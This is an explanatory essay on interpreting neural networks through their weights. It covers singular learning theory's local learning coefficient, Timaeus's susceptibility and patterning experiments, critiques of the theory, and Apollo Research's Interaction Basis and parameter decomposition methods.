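# Interpreting neural networks through their weights and the degeneracy of the loss landscape

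## Weights, activations and degenerate loss landscapes

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a network's outputs fit the data. Nobody specifies the steps the network follows, so researchers have to work backwards from the numbers to the method they encode. Most of this work examines the signals inside a network while it runs. Two research programmes, one at the research organisation Timaeus and one that began at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, start from the trained numbers instead. Both have to deal with the fact that very different settings of these numbers can produce the same behaviour.

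### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a network small enough to work through by hand. The network compresses five numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the original five from those two. The compressed pair is h = Wx, and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Here x is the input, W is a table of numbers with two rows and five columns, b is a list of five offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

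The ten entries of W and the five biases are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The two numbers in h are activations, which change with each input. Together, the fifteen parameters define one point in a fifteen-dimensional parameter space.

Each of the five inputs stands for a feature, a variable that the network represents and uses in its computation. In an image model, a feature might be the presence of a curve. Elhage and colleagues admitted that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

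Column i of W is the direction in which feature i pushes the activations. Only two directions can be perpendicular in two dimensions, and how the trained network arranges its five features depends on how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues found that when the features were nearly always active, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three were not represented. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their columns pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network and gives the general condition that r features in m dimensions can have perpendicular directions if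 r is at most m and must overlap if r is larger.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose the pentagon's columns have length one and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The product Wᵀh is then 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two features further away. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours, though it also lowers the correct output to 0.69, which longer columns can partly offset. Now let features 1 and 3 be active together. Their directions sum to a vector pointing at corner 2, so the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. Superposition is worthwhile only because sparse features are rarely active together.

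Someone who records this network's activations sees two numbers and has to find five features in them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most popular tools for doing this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with a wide middle layer in which only a few units are active at once. Researchers train it to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the dictionary entries match the features. A transcoder has the same wide, sparse middle layer but predicts the next layer's activations from the current ones, so it imitates a step of the computation rather than redescribing the state at one point. Both tools learn from activations, but the network's mechanisms, the parts of its computation that one can study in relative isolation, lie in the parameters.

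### Changing the parameters without changing the behaviour

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For the toy network, it is the average squared difference between input and output. Plotting the loss as a height above each point in parameter space gives a surface called the loss landscape. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, moves across this surface in small, mostly downhill steps. The landscape is degenerate at a point if the loss, or the network's behaviour, hardly changes in some directions from that point.

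Even a single ReLU neuron can compute the same function with different weights. A neuron with an input weight of 3, an output weight of 4 and no bias turns an input of 2 into an activation of 6 and contributes 24 to the next layer. If the input weight doubles to 6 and the output weight halves to 2, the activation becomes 12 and the contribution is still 24. If the neuron has a bias, that has to double too. Any positive factor works, so the original setting lies on a curve of settings that compute the same function. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used this rescaling to show that feedforward ReLU networks are degenerate at every nontrivial setting of their weights.

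Similarly, rotating all the columns of W in the toy network by the same angle leaves the angles between them, and therefore the output, unchanged. Such generic symmetries come from the architecture rather than from training, so they reveal little about what the network has learned. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who set out Timaeus's research agenda, called them "boring" in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Degeneracy that differs from one solution to another is more useful.

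In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) extended the network to six features, still in two dimensions, and proved that both a pentagon and a hexagon are critical points, where the loss landscape has zero slope. The pentagon leaves one feature out. That feature's bias can take any negative value, and its column of W can be any sufficiently short vector, without affecting the loss, so three parameters are free (two entries of W and one bias). In the hexagon, changing the same three parameters raises the loss. The architecture and data are the same in both cases, so the extra freedom is a property of the solution.

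### The learning coefficient

Counting free parameters works for the pentagon. It fails where the set of best parameters crosses itself, because at the crossing one can move along either branch but not along both at once. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate parameters, measures volume instead. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure to the surroundings of a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

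V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate. At a non-degenerate minimum in d dimensions, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ = d/2 and m = 1. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V is proportional to ε^λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses this form in its definition.

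Three losses, each with two parameters, w1 and w2, illustrate the notation. Let both parameters range from −1 to 1, which gives a square of area 4, and set ε = 0.0001.

The loss w1² + w2² is a bowl. The parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius 0.01, which covers about 0.008% of the square. The loss w1² does not depend on w2, so it is a trough. It is below ε when w1 is between −0.01 and 0.01, which is 1% of the square. The loss w1²w2² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form a cross. The region with loss below ε surrounds both arms of the cross, and its share of the square is √ε·(1 − ½ log ε), or 0.01 × 5.6, about 5.6%. The square root gives λ = 1/2, and the single factor of log ε gives m = 2.

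| Loss | Share at ε = 0.0001 | Share at ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² (bowl) | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 | 1 |
| w1² (trough) | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w1²w2² (cross) | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

When ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the volume shrinks by a factor of 100 for the bowl, 10 for the trough and only about 7 for the cross. The values of λ also follow from two rules in Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. For losses in separate variables, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smallest of their coefficients. Since w1² and w2² each have λ = 1/2, w1² + w2² has λ = 1 and w1²w2² has λ = 1/2.

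Curvature is a poor substitute for this calculation. At the centre of the cross every second derivative is zero, which would suggest that neither parameter matters, but λ is 1/2 there. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give cross-shaped minima as a case where the freedom to change parameters is measured by λ rather than by a count of curved directions. Lau and colleagues add that λ, unlike curvature, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

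The simple count does hold for the polygons. A model with six features in two dimensions has 18 parameters, and rotational symmetry removes one, leaving 17. All 17 affect the loss at the hexagon, so λ is half of 17, or 8.5. The pentagon has three fewer parameters that affect the loss, so λ = 7.

In other networks λ can be far below what such a count suggests. Murfet and colleagues got estimates between 0.53 and 0.56 for a ReLU network with 21 parameters, where a non-degenerate minimum would have λ = 10.5. For the most complicated function they tested, counting the directions that matter would have predicted 8. The estimates were higher for more complicated functions, as the theory predicts, but the increases were no larger than the estimates' typical spread.

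A low λ does not necessarily mean that the network has found a simple solution, because the coefficient measures complexity relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w and blends two functions, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity function has λ = 1/2, so the more complicated function is the more degenerate one. They suspect that λ tracks simplicity better in real networks than in this contrived example, but they leave the question open.

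### Why a slightly worse fit can win

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameters. After n data points, it multiplies the probability at each parameter by exp(−n·L), where L is the average loss there on the data, then rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on how well the parameters there fit the data and how many of them fit well.

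The free energy F puts both into one number. It is minus the logarithm of a region's total weight before the rescaling, so the region with the lowest F holds the most probability. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the expansion, which to leading order is

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

with L now the loss at the region's best parameter. The next term is −(m−1)·log log n. For a non-degenerate model λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

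A rough argument connects this to the volumes above. After n data points, a parameter whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum has lost nearly all its posterior weight. The remaining parameters fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume gives both the λ term and the smaller term after it.

A degenerate solution with slightly higher loss can be more probable than a better-fitting one because so many parameters around it are almost as good. Each has a little less probability than the best point of a narrower basin, but together they have more. With enough data, the better-fitting solution becomes more probable, because the penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to n, whereas the benefit of a lower λ grows only with log n. Going from 100 to 1,000 data points multiplies the penalty by ten and the benefit by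 one and a half.

Chen and colleagues checked this on the polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior should move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. In their samples from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. That is good agreement for a formula that strictly holds only as the number of data points goes to infinity. With fewer than about 400 data points, however, they could not classify the samples reliably.

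Developers do not train networks by Bayesian updating, however, and the theory does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the same solutions. In gradient descent runs, Chen and colleagues saw the loss pause near critical points from the same family and then drop as the estimated λ rose. They never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon. They hypothesize that the jumps in ordinary training have Bayesian counterparts.

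### Two uses of the weights

Timaeus studies the weights as a whole and measures the landscape around them, estimating λ in real networks by sampling nearby parameters. For the six-feature network, the result is a number such as 7 or 8.5, which researchers can track through training. A group at Apollo Research, which later moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, instead tries to divide the network into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues treated degeneracy as an obstacle to seeing a network's structure, identified three internal sources of it, and looked for a description of the network without it. The group later turned to parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy network as a test because the right answer is known. Each component should equal W in one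 column and be zero everywhere else, so the pentagon with five features should be split into five components.

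## Timaeus's case for measuring the loss landscape

Timaeus expects the loss landscape to reveal how a network computes because it thinks the landscape helps determine which algorithm the network learns. In its account, the training data and the architecture determine the landscape, and the landscape and the optimiser determine the path that training takes. That path determines the learned algorithm, and therefore how the network behaves on new inputs. Timaeus calls this the S4 correspondence because it relates four kinds of structure, those of the data, the landscape, the learning process and the learned algorithm.

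If the links are strong enough, researchers could infer the algorithm from the geometry around the trained weights. They could also choose training data that lead to the algorithm they want. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), the position paper behind the agenda, argues that most current alignment techniques already work by changing the training data, so they shape a network's structure only indirectly.

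In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from the hypothesis, which they call structural Bayesianism, that the geometry of the loss landscape reflects the network's algorithm. The weight changes that leave the output intact depend on how the parts of the network work together, so the pattern of those changes should carry information about the algorithm.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

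The local learning coefficient λ describes how a volume shrinks, and nobody can compute that volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced uses an average loss instead:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss there, L(w*).
2. Take many steps of noisy gradient descent. Each step moves the weights a little downhill, a little back towards w* and a little in a random direction. The method's full name is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
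3. Average the loss over the points visited.
4. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ, which gives the estimate λ̂ = nβ·(average loss − L(w*)).

nβ sets how strongly the sampler is biased towards low loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back towards w*. After enough steps, the sampler visits a point w with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

A single direction with loss ½μw² shows why this works. The samples along it follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the estimate is ½·nβμ/(nβμ + γ). With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature μ = 1 contributes 0.4995, almost the one half that the theory assigns to it. A flat direction contributes nothing. A direction with μ = 0.001 contributes only 0.25, but the theory also assigns it one half, because any curvature above zero counts in full once nβ is large enough. The estimate therefore depends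 on the sampler's settings as well as on the network. It can be negative if w* is not quite a minimum and the sampler reaches points nearby with lower loss.

Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples often give consistent measurements, even in models with billions of parameters. Choosing the noise level and γ was harder, and Timaeus borrowed techniques from adaptive optimisers to make the results less sensitive to these values.

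### Stages of training and differences between heads

The first language model the group studied in detail was a transformer with 3 million parameters. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. This one has only two layers of eight heads each between input and output. It was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

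In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated λ throughout the training of this model and of a second transformer, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. In both, training fell into distinct periods of change in λ, which coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Some of the boundaries between periods did not show up in the loss. Murfet had predicted from the free energy formula that there should be stages in which the loss hardly changes while λ falls, and the study found one in the language model and two in the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues called the evidence "suggestive", which seems right, since the changes could coincide without one causing the other.

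A later experiment with regression transformers came closer to testing the trade-off between fit and complexity. The networks memorised the tasks when the training data contained few of them, and learned ridge regression, a general method, when it contained many. With an intermediate number, they learned ridge regression first and then switched to memorising the tasks. Timaeus found that λ for the memorising solution grew with the number of tasks, which would explain why that solution eventually became too complex to learn.

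A single λ for the whole network cannot show which part is changing. To refine the measurement, researchers can freeze all the weights except those of one attention head, or compute the loss on a particular kind of data, such as code. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Filan, Timaeus's executive director said that heads with different functions in the 3-million-parameter model had λ curves over training whose shapes were distinct enough to sort the heads automatically. Two induction heads had curves that looked alike until the researchers measured λ on code. Further analysis showed that one of the two had specialised in syntax and punctuation.

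The refined coefficient also led the researchers to a circuit they had not known about. Early in training, individual heads memorise short sequences of tokens, with or without gaps, which the researchers call multigrams. They measured λ relative to a one-layer model that served as a reference for this kind of memorising. After the second stage of training, this value began to fall in the first layer while it was still rising in the second. That suggested that the first layer was losing memorised sequences, and in a handful of cases the researchers confirmed that a sequence had moved to the second layer. They then used ablations, removing parts of the network to see what changed, and found that heads in the two layers now worked together to match nested brackets and quotation marks. Hoogland called this the multigram circuit. The researchers used the coefficient to decide where to look, but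 the evidence that the circuit exists comes largely from the ablations.

### Susceptibilities

The refined coefficient depends on the data, so one can ask how it would change if the data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, call this response a susceptibility. Suppose the training data contained a little more of token y after context x. The susceptibility of a head C to that change is

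χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, L is the average loss, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the weights of C move. The covariance is taken over points from the local sampler, so computing it doesn't require retraining the network. The formula contains a covariance because a small shift in the data changes the probability of each sampled point in proportion to the change in loss at that point.

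A negative χ means that disturbances to a head that raise the average loss also tend to make y less likely, so the head probably helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction. Baker and colleagues compare χ values only after subtracting each head's average.

They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their text datasets and built a response matrix for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that vary together most.

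| Component | Share of variance, layers 1 and 2 | Pattern in the text | Pattern in the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34%, 99.14% | Word boundaries | All heads respond alike |
| 2 | 1.83%, 0.39% | Repeated sequences against word endings | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73%, 0.11% | Closing brackets | Mostly heads that match brackets |

The induction circuit continues repeated text, so after "the cat ... the" it predicts "cat". Heads in the first layer track neighbouring tokens, and induction heads in the second use this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. Earlier ablation studies had identified the heads involved. In all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined, the second component separated exactly these heads from the rest. The third component matched the known bracket heads less clearly. Recovering a known circuit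 is a fair first test, but the second component accounts for under 2% of the variation, and a researcher who did not already know the circuit might not have given that component much attention.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for structure that was not known in advance. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters. One cluster contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contained commas in lists of email addresses. About half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It is unclear from the comparison whether the unmatched clusters reflect structure that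 the autoencoders missed or are artefacts of the clustering.

### Choosing data to obtain a structure

Susceptibilities give the effect of a change in the data on the network. Patterning is the inverse problem of finding the data change that produces a desired effect. *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer that Murfet posted in May 2026, sets out the theory. If dh is a small change in the data mixture and dμ is the resulting change in the measured parts of the network, then dμ = χ·dh, where χ is now the whole response matrix. The smallest data change that achieves a target is

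dh = χ⁺·dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. Each pattern in the data has a matching pattern in the network and a strength that links them. To move the network along one of its patterns, one changes the data along the matching pattern, and a weaker link requires a larger change. Some targets are out of reach because no data change affects them.

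Wang and Murfet first tested this on the induction circuit. They took the tokens that loaded most strongly on the induction side of the second component, multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at 0 and formed sooner at 2 and 4. Models at the normal setting had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those at 4 often had three. The result is not very surprising, since giving these tokens more weight should make a network better at continuing repeated text.

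Their second experiment is harder to explain that way. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that only counts accepts them.

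Both rules reach the same loss, so a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured how each training string would affect each rule's λ, then generated more strings of the kinds that affected one rule's λ much more than the other's. They trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
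| Extra strings with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings raised λ for the nesting solution and left it about the same for counting. All 100 models learned to count, as predicted. Wang and Murfet expected the strings with almost equal counts to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. More models learned nesting, so the intervention succeeded, but not for the reason they had expected. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes very small ones. Users of patterning would therefore need to check each result by retraining.

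*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related objection. A susceptibility describes a distribution around the current weights, whereas continued training follows a single path. The framework does not address whether the response would be the same from one run to the next. Wang and Murfet partly answer this objection for two small tasks with their retrained models.

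The group has also applied its methods to larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to how much a network can be compressed, with experiments on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers. The method computes a susceptibility for every pair of answers in the training data and uses the results to reweight the pairs, to try to remove biases from the scores. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) instead studies simple machines whose workings researchers know exactly.

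### ILIAD

Researchers from both weight-based programmes, including Murfet, Hoogland and Lucius Bushnaq, were due to speak at ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to AI alignment held in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Hoogland was also due to lead a track on singular learning theory. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, put attendance at about 120. They published nine workshop papers more than eight months after the event, and wrote that random assignment often gave reviewers papers outside their expertise. Their account does not cover the talks, and the limited public record of the sessions does not support crediting the meeting with any particular result in either programme.

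### Do the measurements depend on singularities?

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the mathematics of singular learning theory but doubts that it describes real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he points out that the theory's limit requires exact singularities, which almost any small error in the model of the loss destroys.

The cross-shaped loss w1²w2² from the previous section shows how. If we add a millionth of w1² + w2² to it, the landscape still looks like a cross at a coarse scale, with λ = 1/2. At a fine enough scale it is a bowl, with λ = 1, which is the value the theory gives in the limit of infinite data. A Bayesian learner would need well over a trillion data points to distinguish the two. Vaintrob writes that, in the worst case, the number of data points needed before the theory's guarantee applies grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

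The cross is a fairly harmless case because its two scales are so far apart that the approximate landscape gives sensible answers for any realistic amount of data. This approach fails in Vaintrob's main example, where a network has to write a fixed matrix W as the product of two smaller matrices. The answer depends on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. If some of them are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger, the landscape has a singularity and the theory applies.

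In weight matrices from real networks, however, most singular values roughly follow a power law i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, they fall from 1 at i = 1 to 0.16 at i = 100 and 0.06 at i = 1,000. Suppose one treats every value after the hundredth as zero. The values on either side of this cut differ by only 0.4%. A singular value s is clearly nonzero when n is much larger than 1/s², and can be treated as zero only when n is much smaller. Since 1/s² is about 40 on both sides of the cut, n would have to be both much larger and much smaller than 40. Other cuts have the same problem. Vaintrob concludes that in this case the theory is wrong even about the growth rate of the free energy, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

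His second example is networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A statistical physics analysis predicts that each neuron's weights are drawn almost independently from a fixed distribution. The main term in the free energy then comes from the large number of neurons rather than from a basin around any singularity.

Vaintrob still values the measurements. He praises the work on susceptibilities and has used λ̂ to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. He views these measurements as thermodynamic quantities, like the heat capacity of a material, which can be informative whether or not singularities explain them.

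Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide evidence on this from outside Timaeus in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components using interventions alone, then measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training.

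The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was far enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore used small random displacements that preserved the predictions. Within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the loss, and the correction to their estimate was typically about 0.03%. There was also no gap between large and small curvatures, so the estimate kept growing as nβ increased instead of settling. This is what one would expect if Vaintrob is right.

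Ji and colleagues' results on the circuit are mixed. At the end of training, the estimates ranked components much as ablations did, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on natural text with brackets. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, so most of the correlation reflects a trend shared across components. The estimate at high nβ was more specific to individual components, but it barely followed the growth of the circuit's components, with a correlation of 0.09.

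### Does a low coefficient explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse raised a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), arguing that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A low λ makes a solution easier for a Bayesian learner to find, but the solution may still fail on new inputs. It may not even be simple, as the lookup table of Lau and colleagues showed. Completing the explanation would require showing that solutions with low λ tend to generalise in real architectures.

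In a later exchange with another sceptic, Murfet described the early experiments as a way to validate the theory's basic claims on systems where researchers could check the answers. He conceded that the work had not yet produced practical benefits for alignment. The patterning experiments are the group's most direct attempt to produce them.

Bushnaq has put forward an error bound that also holds out of distribution, on data unlike the training data. A standard argument for bounds of this type is short and does not involve singularities. Let U be a region of parameters that holds a share P of the prior probability, and suppose that every parameter in U has a total loss of at most T over a sequence of predictions. A Bayesian learner averages over all parameters, so the probability it gives to the correct sequence is at least P·exp(−T). Its total loss is therefore at most

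T + log(1/P).

If U holds a share of 2^(−100), the learner loses at most 100 bits more than T, however many predictions it makes. Degeneracy still helps, because a wider basin has a larger P. The argument works even if later inputs don't resemble earlier ones, as long as some region of parameters predicts well on all of them and the learner keeps updating after each answer, which a network with fixed weights does not do.

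## Apollo Research's case for decomposing the weights

The Apollo group set out to remove degeneracy rather than measure it, as Timaeus does. In May 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that degeneracy makes a trained network's weights partly arbitrary, and that a researcher can't tell which part is arbitrary by reading the weights directly. They expected a description that stays the same across all equivalent settings of the weights to be easier to interpret, but they had no proof.

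Apollo's researchers first adapted the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory. Because networks that make different mistakes can have the same training loss, the researchers used a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original. They also measured the volume of nearby parameters at a small fixed loss ε instead of letting ε shrink to zero, an idea they credit to Vaintrob. This treats parameter changes that barely affect the behavioural loss as if they had no effect. Twice the resulting coefficient is the effective parameter count. They conjectured that a description of the network without degeneracy would need only that many parameters. They left open how to choose ε.

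### Three sources of degeneracy

The paper identifies three properties of a network's internals that leave its weights free to change. It presents them as a starting point, not a complete list.

**Linearly dependent activations.** Suppose two neurons have the same activation a on every training input, and a neuron in the next layer weights them by 3 and 1, so it receives 4a in total. Adding δ to one weight and subtracting it from the other gives (3 + δ)a + (1 − δ)a, which is still 4a. This works separately for each neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has 100 neurons, one such pair creates 100 free directions. The same happens whenever one activation is a fixed weighted sum of others.

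This freedom exists only on data where the two activations agree. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours weights of 2 and 2 over 3 and 1. With equal weights, the input from these two activations to the next neuron depends only on their sum, even on new inputs where they differ.

With **linearly dependent gradients**, the redundancy lies in how later layers use a layer's output. The gradient for a neuron measures how much the network's outputs would change if the neuron's total input rose slightly. If two neurons always have the same gradient, one can add δ to the weight from an earlier neuron to the first and subtract δ from the weight from that earlier neuron to the second. The outputs stay the same if δ is small, but may change if it is larger, because gradients describe only small changes.

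**ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.** When two ReLU neurons are always on or off together, their weights can change in some directions without changing the network's output. If the neurons receive total inputs p and q and have outgoing weights u and v, they contribute pu + qv to the next layer when they are on. If the first neuron's incoming weights change so that it receives p + ½q, and v is lowered by ½u, the contribution becomes (p + ½q)u + q(v − ½u), which still equals pu + qv. Both neurons also switch on and off as before. A group of ten such neurons can have up to 100 of these free directions, ten of which are the rescalings that any ReLU neuron allows.

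### The Interaction Basis

The same paper introduced the Interaction Basis, which describes each layer's activations in new coordinates. This removes the freedom that comes from dependent activations and gradients, but not the freedom from synchronised ReLUs. The method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the activations vary, drops those with almost no variation, and rescales the others to equal variance. It then rotates the axes to line up with the directions that most affect the network's output, and drops any direction with no effect.

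In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) developed a version that needs less compute and uses each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. The method drops a direction that no later layer uses, even if the activations vary a lot along it, whereas PCA alone would rank that direction highly.

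In both versions, a layer can have no more features than dimensions, so neither could describe the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. The group knew about superposition but chose to test the simpler possibility first.

They compared the method with PCA on several networks. To measure how sparsely features interact, they removed the weakest links between features in neighbouring layers and counted how many links a network needed to keep its performance.

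The modular addition networks were five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Across the five networks, PCA produced about 14 features in the middle layer that were irrelevant to the output, and the new method produced three. The new basis needed fewer links than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the other layer in only three. Its features were no more likely than PCA's to represent a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm these networks learn.

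The clearest success came on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, six of them animals and four vehicles. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified only about 47% of images correctly. The method produced sparser interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the network uses it to distinguish animals from vehicles.

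Little of this carried over to language models. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 85 million parameters by the group's count, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. PCA found much the same, and most of the other directions were hard to interpret. Removing 80 to 95% of the links in either basis caused a relatively large increase in loss. The new basis did slightly better, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new basis was consistently sparser in the attention and feedforward layers. The researchers found no modules, groups of features that interact mainly with each other, in either model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the limit on the number of features was the cause. They didn't test that explanation in these experiments, but it fits the results, and it led them to look for a method that could handle superposition.

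### Components that the network can do without

Lee Sharkey, also at Apollo, had co-written an early report on sparse autoencoders in 2022 but had grown dissatisfied with them, partly because larger dictionaries split features into ever finer ones, with no clear stopping point. He suggested decomposing a network's parameters into directions that the network uses only occasionally. Bushnaq worked with him to turn this into a method, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., January 2025) introduced it as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD).

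APD uses degeneracy differently from the Interaction Basis, which removes directions that are free on the whole dataset. APD looks for directions that are free on some inputs but not on others. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue along one direction in parameter space. Removing that part of the weights changes the output on a prompt about the sky, but should make no difference on a prompt about tax law.

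The decomposition writes the full list of parameters θ as a sum of components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, with three aims:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original parameters.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component has low rank and spans few layers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to, so a rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

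The aims only work together. A single component equal to the whole network would be faithful, and no input would need more than one component, but it would explain nothing, so the components must also be simple. Without faithfulness, the components could reproduce the network's outputs by a method the network does not use.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the original network on some inputs and compute the gradient of each output with respect to every parameter.
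2. Use these gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions, and run the network a second time with this sum as its parameters.
4. Adjust those components so that the second output moves closer to the original.

In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs. Further penalties keep the sum of all components close to θ and the rank of the active ones low. Exact attributions would require a separate run for every combination of removed components, so the method approximates them with gradients.

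Braun and colleagues tried the method on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. In the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, APD found one component for each column of W. Ordinary matrix factorisation can't do this, because W has rank two and would yield at most two pieces. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. The method was brittle in this case and needed a special adjustment. A version with 40 features in ten dimensions worked more easily.

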